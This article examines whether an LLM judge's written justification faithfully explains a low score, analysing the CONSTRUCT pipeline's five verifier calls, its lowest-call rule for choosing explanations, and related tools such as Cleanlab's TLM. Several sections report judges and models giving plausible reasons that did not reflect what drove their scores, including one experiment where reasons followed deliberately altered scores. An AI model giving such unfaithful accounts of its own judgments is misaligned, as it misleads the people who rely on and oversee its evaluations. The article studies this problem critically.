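# Whether a judge model's written justification can be trusted as an account of why an output was rated low

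## What would it mean for a judge's justification to be faithful?

A judge model, or verifier, is a language model prompted to assess the output of another model, the generator. Developers use judges to compare systems, prepare training data and pick out answers that a person should check, mostly because human reviewers cost more and work more slowly. According to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a judge can return a result such as a score or ranking, an explanation of that result, and suggestions for improving the output. Papers also call the explanation a rationale or a justification.

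*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) uses an invoice example to illustrate CONSTRUCT, a pipeline that scores outputs with a judge model. A generator has to extract the date from a line of text that gives it as February 12, 2024, but it returns 2024-02-31. CONSTRUCT scores this date at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 and explains in one sentence that the date is invalid and does not match the one in the text. The pipeline sends each output to the judge several times. Each request, or verifier call, yields an intermediate score, and the pipeline combines these into a final score. It shows the user the justification from the call that scored lowest.

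Anyone can check the sentence's claim about the invoice, since February has no 31st day. But most readers will also take the sentence as an explanation of why the number came out at 0.03, which they can't check by looking at the invoice.

### Which comes first, the reason or the score

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it computes each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. A reason written before the score can therefore influence the score, but one written afterwards cannot. The request for a reason can influence the score in either case, because it is in the prompt from the start. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision.

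Designers of judges have drawn opposite lessons from this. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) criticised the prompts then in use for requesting the conclusion first, arguing that an explanation generated afterwards could not support it. Its own template asked for the evidence before the score. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which uses a judge to grade answers about mobile network security, has the judge output four numbers and then a short rationale, so that the rationale cannot influence the numbers.

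The evidence is mixed on whether a judge scores better when it gives the score before or after its explanation. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), asking for the score first improved agreement with human annotators and cut the tokens needed per judgment from about 150 to 10. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained themselves before the verdict with judges that gave only the verdict, and found that many were less consistent without the explanation. On the harder of two test sets, the consistency of a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, worsened by 52%, while a few of the strongest models stayed steady or improved slightly. So writing text before a verdict can change the verdict, but this doesn't show that the stated reasons caused the change. A judge could write down a fault, benefit from the extra computation,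 and still base its score on something else.

Reasoning models add a complication because they work through a problem internally before they write the visible answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) used ten of them as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in one task varied how much internal reasoning preceded the verdict. Even when such a judge writes its justification before its score, it may have already determined the score during its internal reasoning.

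### Plausible, correct and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), called an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its result. A judge's justification is therefore faithful if it reports what produced the score. Because a judge makes claims about another model's work, its justifications need a third term, *correct*, which applies when the fault named is present in the output.

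A justification can be plausible, correct or faithful without being either of the other two. Suppose an American invoice is dated 03/04/2024 and the generator correctly returns March 4. The judge gives a low score because a label in the prompt attributes the answer to a small, cheap model, but it writes that the generator swapped the day and the month. This justification is plausible because many readers would accept it, but it is incorrect because the date is right, and unfaithful because the label caused the low score.

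Suppose instead that the date on the invoice is February 28, 2023, and the output gives February 29. The same label lowers the score, but the judge writes that the date does not exist. This justification is correct, because 2023 was not a leap year, but it is not faithful, because it leaves out the label. It also fails to convince a hurried reader who remembers seeing a February 29. A justification can also be faithful without being correct or convincing. Suppose a judge marks down a correct date because the vendor's name contains a hyphen, and gives that as its reason. The justification is faithful because deleting the hyphen would bring the score back up, but a hyphen does not make a date wrong, and nobody will believe that it does.

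Mistakes and unfaithfulness are separate failings. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models in general can get an answer wrong and still give a faithful account of the reasoning that led to it.

Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They gave the example of a system in which a separate component, trained on written explanations, explains the model's decision afterwards. Such text aims at plausibility and carries no guarantee of faithfulness. *TRACE* (2025), a system that rates the reliability of statements on the web, similarly uses one model to produce a score and another to write the reasons, given the statement and the score. Its developers altered some scores before passing them to the second model, for example changing a 0.3 to a 0.8, and in 89% of cases the reasons followed the altered score. They count this as a success because it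 shows that the reasons stay consistent with the score. It also shows how readily a model will supply reasons for a score that no assessment produced. An ordinary judge model does both jobs itself, so whatever drove its score may also shape its reasons.

### Three claims in one sentence

When a pipeline answers the question "why did this output get a low score?" with a justification, the user is likely to hear three claims:

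1. The fault is in the output.
2. The fault moved the judge that named it.
3. The fault accounts for the final score.

Later sections test these claims separately because they call for different evidence. Comparing the output with the invoice shows whether the fault is there. Correcting only the date and asking the same judge again tests whether the fault affected its score. If the score stays near the bottom, something else was keeping it low. Testing whether the fault explains the final score requires knowing what the other calls returned and how the pipeline combined them. A wrong date may well have lowered the score from the call that named it, while the final score is low mainly because other calls found the total amount wrong. Or the call that named the date may have reacted to something irrelevant while the other calls reacted to the date. In that case, the fault explains the final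 score but did not affect the call whose justification the user reads.

Rerunning the judge once with a corrected date proves little. The same model can give different answers to the same input, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even removing a comma can change a prediction. No one can observe the decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

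### Can a model report its own reasons at all?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanation of its own output cannot be a faithful account of how it produced that output. The model writes the explanation just as it wrote the output, by predicting one token after another, so the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model". A real account of the mechanism would draw on the training data, parameters or internal activations that produced the original output. The model cannot consult any of these while it writes, so Sarkar concludes that its text cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but it does not make the explanation more faithful. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside what they are supposed to explain. The argument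 does not depend on the task, so it also applies to a judge's score and justification.

A judge model that cannot look up its own activations may still be right about what caused its output. Similarly, a patient who says that the heat made her faint can be right without having observed her own blood vessels. An impossible date in the text being rated might both lower the score and make "this date is impossible" what the model is most likely to write next. The justification would then name the true cause, even though the model did not inspect its activations to find it.

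*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *causally* faithful if the answer depends on it, so it must be written before the answer. It is *explanatorily* faithful if it describes the decision accurately, whether it was written before or after the answer. The definition of "faithful" given above requires only explanatory faithfulness.

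Experiments can test whether models' explanations are faithful. Siegel and colleagues inserted single words into classification questions, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. One question asked whether a text about an older man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. When they added "greyish" before "building", Qwen2.5-72B went from 99.8% for "neutral" to 93.8% for "entailment", but its explanation didn't mention the word. In another example, adding "exultantly" changed the answer and the explanation did mention it. Across 75 models, faithfulness rose with size within each family.

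Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by their use in prediction. A model reads a profile, of a heart patient for instance, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. A second model has to guess how the first will answer for a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

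gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the accuracy of the guesses from 72.5% to about 82%, which is about 35% of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models tested, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. The researchers then substituted explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. These also helped, but by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points less.

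That difference, though small, counts against Sarkar's "impossible", since it suggests that a model's account of itself contains something an outsider with the same question and answer could not supply. Most of the help came from what another competent model would also have written about the case, and between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all the guessing models to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between two groups of pedestrians and let the car go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders of the groups were exchanged. All these models were explaining their own answers to classification questions, so the results refute the claim of impossibility but don't show how often a judge's justification is faithful when it scores another model's work.

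Human graders may also give justifications that don't reflect how they reached a mark. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) audited 400 gradings in which ten tutors marked 100 school essays on ten criteria and highlighted passages as evidence. They reconstructed scores from the marks that had cited evidence, then deleted parts of the record. Removing a criterion such as Description or Characters lowered the reconstructed score by about 25% on average, while removing highlighted passages hardly changed it. The researchers suggest that tutors may pick such passages mainly to justify a mark they have already given.

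Part of this contrast follows from their formula, which gives every passage under a criterion the same value and averages these values, so removing one of several passages cannot change the result. They also kept the tutors' marks fixed, so the audit tests whether the explanations are coherent, not what caused the marks. A simpler analysis that did not depend on the reconstruction found that the number of passages a tutor cited under each criterion accounted for only 16% of the variation in total marks. More direct support comes from older psychology research they cite, by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), on how often people fail to report what drove their decisions and give a coherent story instead.

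### What studies of judges had checked

Research on judge models was slow to examine faithfulness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) reviewed commonly cited work and found several studies in which judges agreed better with human scores when they wrote out their reasoning. None of these studies had examined whether the explanations were faithful. Some did not evaluate the explanations at all, and others looked at whether they were coherent, or consistent and stable. This evidence establishes only what measurement theory calls *face validity*, meaning that the results look plausible.

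The criticism seems right. A judge that always marked down answers from one company, and always wrote clearly that the tone was too informal, would pass checks for coherence and stability even though its justifications were unfaithful every time. Chehbouni and colleagues did not claim to have covered the whole literature, and newer work has begun to fill the gap. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) sets out a causal framework for rationalisation in judges and has them evaluate summaries, some written by language models and others by older programs that extract sentences from the source.

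## How does a pipeline choose which justification to show?

When a pipeline queries a judge several times about the same output, it collects several justifications and needs a rule for choosing which one to show. CONSTRUCT, the pipeline behind the invoice example, makes five verifier calls and shows the text from one of them. Goh and Mueller, who developed it at the software company Cleanlab, published the five prompts, the formulas that turn the replies into scores, and the rule for picking the text.

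CONSTRUCT works on structured outputs, in which the generator fills in a fixed set of named fields such as vendor, date, amount and currency. It gives each field a score and the whole output a "document score". Users can get an explanation of either score.

### Why there are five calls

Goh and Mueller found that a judge rating a whole output at once regularly missed mistakes in some fields. Having it rate every field in a single call made it check them all, but it caught errors less reliably than with a separate call for each field. Separate calls are slow and expensive, and one company with more than 50 fields per document hit its provider's limits on how much text it could send. As a compromise, CONSTRUCT makes five calls however many fields there are, and varies the instructions so that the judge is less likely to make the same mistake every time.

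CONSTRUCT runs the judge calls in parallel, so one call cannot use the results of another. It also sets a time limit and ignores replies that miss it. If the call that would have given the lowest score is too slow, the user sees a justification from a different call.

### What the judge has to write

Goh and Mueller number their prompts. The names in this table describe what each one is for.

| Prompt | What the judge writes | How the reply becomes a number |
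|---|---|---|
| Critique | An argument of up to 300 words for why the output might be wrong, then a confidence from 0 to 100 | Document score: the confidence divided by 100 |
| Numeric field | For each field, an argument for why the value might be wrong, then a confidence from 0 to 100 | Field scores: each confidence divided by 100 |
| Five-step field | For each field, a short reason for doubt or for certainty, then one of five ratings | Field scores: Certain 1, Mostly Certain 0.75, Somewhat Certain 0.5, Uncertain 0.25, Likely Incorrect 0 |
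| Fault list | An overall explanation, a list of suspect fields with a reason for each, then a confidence from 0 to 100 | Document score: the confidence divided by 100. Field scores: 0.1 if listed, 0.9 if not |
| Evidence | An overall explanation based on the evidence for each field, a list of suspect fields with reasons, then a rating from 0 to 10 | Document score: the rating divided by 10. Field scores: 0.1 if listed, 0.9 if not |

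In all five prompts, the judge writes its text before giving a score, so what it writes can influence the score. All five also describe the generator as an untrustworthy AI assistant. This wording never changes, so it cannot explain why one output scores lower than another, but it may lower all scores and encourage the judge to look for something to criticise.

The critique and numeric field prompts require the judge to argue that the output might be wrong, even if it looks perfect. An objection written in response to either prompt is therefore weak evidence that the judge found a problem. The five-step prompt is more neutral because it lets the judge explain why it is certain that a value is right.

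The instructions also affect the scores. Under the numeric field prompt, the judge should never score a value above 50 if it cannot verify it. Under the fault list and evidence prompts, the judge should rate the whole output very low if even one field is suspect. The judge does not rate individual fields in these two calls, so CONSTRUCT assigns 0.1 to the fields the judge listed and 0.9 to the rest. Goh and Mueller also considered using the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens, but found them too overconfident and noisy.

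### From five replies to one score

Three of the calls produce a document score directly. For the two field calls, CONSTRUCT calculates one by taking the harmonic average of the field scores. With n fields scoring s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

document score from one field call = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Suppose an output has seven fields, and the judge gives six of them 1.0 and one 0.1. The harmonic average is 7 / (6 + 10), or 0.44, while the ordinary average is 6.1 / 7, or 0.87. Goh and Mueller chose the harmonic average because one wrong field makes the whole output wrong, so a single bad score should count heavily.

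The effect weakens as the number of fields grows. One of the paper's test datasets has 56 fields. If 55 of them score 1.0 and one scores 0.1, the harmonic average is 56 / 65, or 0.86. But if the low field scores 0.001, the average falls to about 0.05. Both field prompts also allow a score of exactly 0, which makes the formula divide by zero. The paper does not explain how the code handles this.

The final document score is the mean of the five document scores. The final score for each field is the mean of only four scores, because the critique call does not rate fields. In the following invented example, one of the seven fields is doubtful, and the other six get full marks in both field calls.

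| Call | Document score | Score for the doubtful field |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | 0.35 | none |
| Numeric field | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Five-step field | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Fault list | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Evidence | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Final score (average) | 0.39 | 0.14 |

### The lowest call supplies the text

To explain a low score, CONSTRUCT finds the call with the lowest intermediate score and returns the part of the judge's reply labelled "explanation". For a single field, it considers only the four calls that produce field scores. In the example, the explanation for the document score of 0.39 comes from the fault list call, which gave 0.15.

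This rule needs no further model call, and it selects text from a call that ended in a low score, so the text is likely to contain a specific objection. The judge also wrote the text before the number, so the stated reason could have affected that call's score. The next section addresses the separate question of whether that reason also explains the average of all the calls.

Which call gives the lowest score depends partly on the scales. In the example, the numeric field call gave the doubtful field only 0.10, but the harmonic average turned this into a document score of 0.44. The fault list call, which was instructed to score very low for any problem, easily came out lowest. With 56 fields, the numeric field call's document score would have been 0.86. The explanation for a long output will therefore tend to come from one of the three prompts that rate the output as a whole, unless a field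 call scores some field very close to 0.

For single fields, the difference in scales has the opposite effect. A field on the judge's fault list gets 0.1, so a field call that returns 0 always takes precedence. When a value is blatantly wrong, the explanation should come from one of the two field prompts, even if the judge described the error better in the fault list.

### What the published rule leaves open

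The rule does not cover ties, which the scoring makes likely. In the invented example, three calls share the lowest score for the doubtful field, and each has its own text about it. A tie also occurs in one of Goh and Mueller's published examples. The source text says that Crestview could sell "its stake in us", and the generator left the company field empty and entered "us" as a location. The company field's final score was 0.05, which is possible under the published formula only if both field calls gave 0 and both listing calls flagged the field, since (0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.05. The user sees one explanation, which correctly points out that Crestview is missing, but the rule does not determine which of the two field calls it came from.

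The paper also does not specify what CONSTRUCT shows when the critique call scores lowest, since the critique prompt has no part labelled "explanation". CONSTRUCT could show the judge's argument of up to 300 words, which the judge had to write regardless of its assessment of the output. Or it could show the explanation from the next-lowest call, but then the text would not come from the call that scored lowest.

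The two field prompts raise the opposite problem, because they produce an explanation for every field but none for the output as a whole. When one of these calls gives the lowest document score for a seven-field output, the pipeline has seven explanations to choose from. Showing the one for the lowest-scoring field would make sense, but the rule does not specify this.

Finally, the rule does not fit the published explanations of fields that passed. In the Crestview example, the date field scored 0.95, the highest value the formula allows. That score requires 1.0 from both field calls and 0.9 from both listing calls, so the listing calls gave the lowest scores. But in those calls the judge gives separate reasons only for the fields it suspects, and the date field still has its own published explanation, that the text contains no dates. CONSTRUCT's code must therefore do something that the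 rule in the appendix leaves out, although users have less need of an explanation when a field scores well.

The public software doesn't settle these questions, because its scores don't match the paper's formula. Cleanlab offers a scoring service called the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) and has released an open-source version. In *Scoring Structured Output Responses with TLM*, Cleanlab's tutorial for that version, several fields score 0.999 and one scores 0.001. With the paper's fixed values of 0.1 and 0.9, every score would have to be between 0.05 and 0.95. The invoice example's scores of 0.03 for the date and 0.99 for the vendor also fall outside this range. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, had already published the same invoice scores and explanations as TLM output. The released software may therefore also choose its explanations differently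 from the method in the paper.

The tutorial also selects explanations when it prints them. TLM stores an explanation for every field, but a helper function prints only those for low-scoring fields. In one case, the generator entered "Investment Account" as an account number and "Fleta London" as a first name. The function printed the objections to these two values and omitted the explanations for the two fields that passed.

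### What the benchmark measured

Goh and Mueller tested whether CONSTRUCT's scores distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. They had five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, extract information from financial text, messages containing personal data, insurance claims and data tables. They built or corrected all four datasets after finding many errors in the reference answers of existing ones. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge throughout.

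The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a lower score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 means that every wrong output ranks below every correct one, and random scores would give 0.5. For document scores, CONSTRUCT had a higher AUROC on every dataset and for all five generators than a single call to an ordinary judge and, where available, the generator's own token probabilities. CONSTRUCT also did better on individual fields than a judge called separately for each field.

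Scores for single fields are useful because a model can get nearly every field right and still make errors in more than half of its outputs. On the personal data, GPT-5 filled in 97.9% of fields correctly, but only 46% of its outputs had no errors. A reviewer who knows only that an output is suspect has to check all 56 fields.

The evaluation of CONSTRUCT did not test its explanations. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the results would have been the same if CONSTRUCT had deleted every explanation or attached each one to the wrong output. Goh and Mueller's two additional measures also use only the scores. They are the share of real errors among the lowest-scoring outputs and the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong outputs. In their discussion, Goh and Mueller nonetheless present the explanations as showing users why a field may be wrong.

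They also removed one call at a time, which lowered AUROC by a relative 3.2% (numeric field) to 5.7% (evidence). Removing the critique call caused the second-largest loss, 4.4%, although its prompt has no part labelled "explanation". Adding further calls improved the result by less than 1%. Every call thus helps the final score perform better, but the explanation comes from only one of them.

### Low scores that no fault explains

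CONSTRUCT's predecessor shows that a score can be low without any judge having objected to the output. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, introduced BSDetector, which combines two measurements:

confidence = 0.7 × consistency + 0.3 × self-reflection

To measure consistency, BSDetector puts the question to the model five more times, with settings that make its answers vary, and compares each new answer with the original. A small classifier estimates the probability that the two contradict each other. The similarity of each pair is then:

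similarity = 0.8 × (1 − probability of contradiction) + 0.2 × match

Here match is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Consistency is the average over the five pairs.

For self-reflection, BSDetector has the model judge its own answer twice. Each time, the model writes an analysis and then chooses correct (1), incorrect (0) or not sure (0.5), and BSDetector averages the two scores. Chen and Mueller preferred these choices to a scale from 0 to 100 because the models they tried nearly always rated themselves above 90. CONSTRUCT later used that scale in three of its five prompts, two of which tell the model to be strict.

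Suppose the model twice judges its answer correct, but five new answers all contradict it. Consistency is 0, self-reflection is 1, and the confidence score is only 0.3. Both analyses defend the answer, so it would make no sense to show either as the reason for the low score. BSDetector avoided this problem by returning only the number.

Self-reflection, the part of BSDetector that involved a written assessment, was sometimes of little use by itself. When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered commonsense questions, self-reflection alone achieved an AUROC of 0.506, barely better than chance, while the full method reached 0.769. On school mathematics, self-reflection did much better, at 0.831, against 0.951 for the full method. The models tested are old, and current ones may assess their own answers far better. But when a score also depends on consistency, a judge's text can account for at most part of it.

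TLM works in a similar way and does return explanations. According to Cleanlab's reference page for the software, its default setting compares eight sampled answers and also asks the model to reflect on the answer it is scoring. In the documentation for Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)*, the company lists four kinds of reason for a low score:

- The model came close to giving a different answer that contradicts this one.
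- Reflection turned up factual errors or faulty reasoning.
- The request is unclear, or it calls for knowledge that the model is unsure about.
- The request or the answer is unlike the data used to train the model.

Only the errors found on reflection are faults in the output. The other reasons concern the request or the model and can apply to a good answer. Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM* notes that a correct answer may score low if the model would probably get similar questions wrong, or if the question has no single right answer. A judge that has to explain such a score by naming a fault would have to invent one.

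Cleanlab's *Data Annotation/Labeling with TLM* shows how TLM combines different kinds of reason in its explanations. In one example, a bank customer's message about changing a card's PIN is labeled "spare card", and TLM scores the label at 0.02. The explanation starts with a judge's objection that the message is clearly about changing a PIN. It then adds, in a stock sentence, that the model's possible answers were inconsistent, and gives an alternative answer, "change pin".

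In another case, a customer wants to apply for a Visa card, and the model has chosen the label "other". The score is 0.15, but the justification has only a full stop in place of the judge's objection. The rest is the stock sentence and the alternative "cards and currency", which was the right label.

The stock sentence has an advantage over a judge's own prose because it refers to a comparison of answers that the software used to calculate the score. But it tells the user less about the output. It does not identify a mistake or show how much the inconsistency lowered the score, and it comes with a warning that the alternative answer may also be wrong. High scores also get a fixed text. In Cleanlab's *Quickstart*, the answer that Paris is the capital of France scores 0.9998, with the explanation that TLM did not find a reason to doubt it.

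The final score can also differ clearly from the one the judge's text recommends. In one example from the Cleanlab documentation, a model gives the ISBN of a novel. The explanation calls the answer factually incorrect and recommends a score close to zero, but TLM's score is 0.41.

### Reasons produced after the score

The same documentation describes a separate function that returns an explanation after scoring. The user passes it the question, the answer and the finished result. Cleanlab recommends this for configurations that do not record explanations during scoring, and for users who find the recorded explanations unhelpful or generic. It advises those users to switch off the recording and call the function afterwards.

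The documentation does not describe how the function works, but the advice makes sense only if the function can produce a different text from the one recorded during scoring. That text would be written after the score and could not have influenced it. A user who follows the advice may therefore replace a text from the scoring process with one that is more plausible but less faithful. The TRACE experiment showed that a model readily justifies a score it is given.

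Cleanlab also tells users to treat an odd-looking explanation as strong evidence against the answer, on the grounds that a model that cannot explain itself sensibly should not be trusted. This is a poor rule when TLM scores another model's output, because a nonsensical explanation is then evidence about the judge, and the generator's answer may be fine. The rule also makes the explanation impossible to fault, since a convincing one and a garbled one would both confirm the low score.

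A reason can also come after the score without a language model writing it. DeepEval, a framework for testing applications built on language models, has a mode for checking whether an answer is relevant to the question. A model called Jev, which the documentation distinguishes from a language model, responds to three prompts: whether every statement is relevant, whether the answer addresses the question directly, and how much of it is relevant. DeepEval turns each response into a value between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average:

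score = (2 × every statement relevant + addresses the question + share relevant) / 4

If the values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.425. The user is shown the three responses and their probabilities as the reason. This list covers everything that went into the score, which an explanation from CONSTRUCT's lowest-scoring call cannot do. But it would not show which statement was irrelevant or why Jev responded as it did.

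An explanation may also pass through other software before anyone reads it. MLflow, a platform for tracking machine-learning experiments, can run DeepEval's tests and store the results. It converts the score into a yes or no, depending on whether the output passed, and moves the score and the pass mark into metadata. It attaches DeepEval's reason to the yes or no as the "rationale". An output can therefore fail because someone raised the pass mark, while the rationale beside the "no" discusses only the output.

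## Does the lowest-scoring call's justification explain the final score?

If every verifier call reports its own reasons faithfully, the justification CONSTRUCT shows the user accurately explains why one call gave a low score. But the user reads it next to the final score, which averages five calls (or four, for a single field). Whether the justification also explains that average depends on what the other calls returned, as two invented sets of document scores show.

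| | Scores from the five calls | Final score | Final score without the lowest call |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harsh call | 0.90, 0.85, 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Five similar calls | 0.30, 0.32, 0.28, 0.31, 0.27 | 0.296 | 0.303 |

In the first set, one call pulled down a score that would otherwise have been good, so the reasons for that call's score account for the drop. In the second set, the call that returned 0.27 barely changed the final score. Its justification is one of five, and the other four calls may have scored the output low for different reasons. If its score was low because of the invoice date and the other four were low because of the total amount, a user who corrected only the date would still have a wrong invoice and a score near 0.30.

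The effect of the lowest call on the average is:

drop = (average of the other four scores − lowest score) / 5

This gives 0.15 for the first set and less than 0.01 for the second. Because no score can be negative, leaving out the lowest of five scores raises the average by at most a quarter. A final score of 0.20 could therefore rise no higher than 0.25, and the Crestview output's document score of 0.10 no higher than 0.13. One call can be responsible for a mildly low score, but a very low one always reflects low scores from several calls. A single call therefore matters least for very low scores, which are the ones users most want explained.

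One justification can still explain all the calls' scores if the same error lowered them all. This is likely when only one field is wrong. But the Crestview output and the invoice each had two wrong fields, so different errors could have lowered different calls' scores. Explaining each field separately, as CONSTRUCT also does, reduces this problem.

### What the published scores reveal

Goh and Mueller published four worked examples with final scores but no intermediate ones. A listing call (one that uses the fault list or evidence prompt) can give a field only 0.1 or 0.9, and the five-step call can give only five values, so the field scores narrow down what the calls could have returned. The following calculations assume that all four field-scoring calls returned in time and that the scores follow the paper's formula, which the released software does not follow.

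| Field and error | Final score | What the four calls must have returned | Score without the lowest call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company: left empty | 0.05 | Both field calls 0, both listing calls 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Location: "us" | 0.1875 | Both listing calls 0.1, field calls totalling 0.55 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| Insured objects: an invented object | 0.25 | Either both listing calls 0.1 and field calls totalling 0.8, or one listing call 0.1, the other 0.9 and both field calls 0 | 0.30 to 0.33 |
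| Compass direction: "NE Northeast" instead of "Northeast" | 0.75 | At most one listing call 0.1 | 0.83 to 0.97 |

Seven fields in the examples have a critical explanation, and four of those fields, including Crestview's empty company field, score 0.05. All four calls must have rejected a value for it to score that low, so the published explanation probably expresses a shared objection, but the score alone doesn't show whether the calls had the same reasons.

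The compass direction is different. Its four scores must total 3.0. If both listing calls had flagged it, they would have contributed only 0.2, and the two field calls could have added at most 2, so no more than one listing call flagged the field. If one did, both field calls gave full marks, and three of the four calls found no problem. If neither did, the field calls gave lower scores, such as 0.7 and 0.5.

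The explanation shown to the user is a complaint that "NE Northeast" is redundant and not a valid direction. The complaint is justified, since the value was wrong, and it comes from the call that lowered the score most. In every combination of call scores that gives 0.75, the lowest call accounts for at least 62% of the shortfall from the maximum of 0.95. But the complaint doesn't explain why the score is as high as 0.75. At least two of the four calls accepted the value, and the user never sees their reasons.

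The score of 0.25 for the insured objects is harder to interpret. The generator had invented an object with a made-up identifier, and the explanation correctly calls this an unsupported assumption. All four calls may have given partial scores, such as 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Or three calls may have rejected the field while one listing call accepted it. The user would see 0.25 either way, possibly with the same explanation.

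### The lowest of several noisy scores

A judge can score the same output differently each time, so some of the difference between five calls is chance. Taking the lowest score therefore tends to select a call that scored low partly by chance.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation for GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in CONSTRUCT's benchmark, and for GPT-4o-mini. Each model scored the answers to 29 questions 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, or roughly 0.06 on CONSTRUCT's scale. Noise made up about 23% of the variance in GPT-4.1-mini's scores and 42% in GPT-4o-mini's.

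If five scores vary randomly around the same value and follow a normal distribution, the lowest will on average be 1.16 standard deviations below that value. With a standard deviation of 0.06, five calls whose scores vary around 0.30 would typically produce a lowest score of about 0.23. In the second invented set, the scores differ by no more than 0.05, so a different call could easily score lowest in another run, and the user would see a different justification. In the first set, the harsh call scored 0.70 below the next lowest, more than ten times the standard deviation, and would almost certainly score lowest again.

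Since CONSTRUCT's judge writes its justification before the score, an unusually harsh score may well follow an unusually harsh justification. Averaging the scores cancels some of this variation. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, averaging three judges built on different models brought the scores 35% to 37% closer to human ratings. The justification comes from a single call, so its variation is not averaged out.

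Yagubyan repeated identical prompts, while CONSTRUCT uses five different prompts, which adds variation that is not random. When Yagubyan reworded a prompt for comparing two answers without changing its meaning, GPT-4.1-mini's usual choice changed on three of ten questions. Nearly all the scored answers were also good, averaging above 9 out of 10, and scores for poor outputs may vary more. The judges were not fully consistent even at a temperature of zero, which minimizes randomness in the model's choice of words. In the comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini departed from its majority verdict 7.9% of the time at that setting, down from 13.9%.

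Picking the highest or lowest of several noisy scores can be very unstable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a judge score eight versions of each of 39 tables in three rounds. About 69% of the versions received the same score every time, but only 16 tables had the same top-scoring version, or group of tied versions, in all three rounds. The experiment looked for the highest score among different outputs, but picking the lowest-scoring of several calls has the same problem whenever the scores are close.

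Other measurements of consistency between runs are mixed. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on a set of open-ended questions, yet it gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images, reports very small differences between three rounds of scoring, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, found that average scores hardly moved over ten runs. But these last two results are for averages over many outputs, in which random errors largely cancel out, while the lowest-call rule is applied to one output at a time.

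### Prompts that ask for criticism

The lowest-call rule can show the user an objection that the judge wrote only because CONSTRUCT's critique or numeric field prompt required one. For instance, a judge could argue that a date might be ambiguous, decide it is almost certainly right, and score it 85. If the other calls scored it higher, the user would see the argument against the date.

Several studies have measured how such instructions affect what judges report. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether a piece of code met the description of a programming task. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for a short explanation, and a third asked for the reasons for any "no" and a corrected version. The table shows how often three of the models rejected correct code on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

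| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |

The models gave the verdict first, so the explanation could not have changed it. Asking for one apparently made GPT-4o stricter. The effect was much smaller for Claude, and asking Gemini only for an explanation slightly reduced its false rejections. GPT-4o also stopped accepting faulty code on this set, so part of the change was a shift towards caution. Across all models and tasks, nearly half of the reasons for rejecting correct code were broad claims of faulty logic, often without an example that would show the code failing.

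A prompt's wording can also influence which fault a judge names. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), judges looked for errors in chains of reasoning. Giving them definitions of three kinds of error raised detection of omissions by 48 points without increasing false alarms. Telling them specifically to check for omissions added another 11 points, but it also raised the share of error-free texts in which they reported an error from 20% to 50% and made them worse at finding contradictions and invented facts. CONSTRUCT's fault list prompt warns repeatedly about missing and incomplete information. If this has a similar effect, the judge's explanations will overstate how often something is missing.

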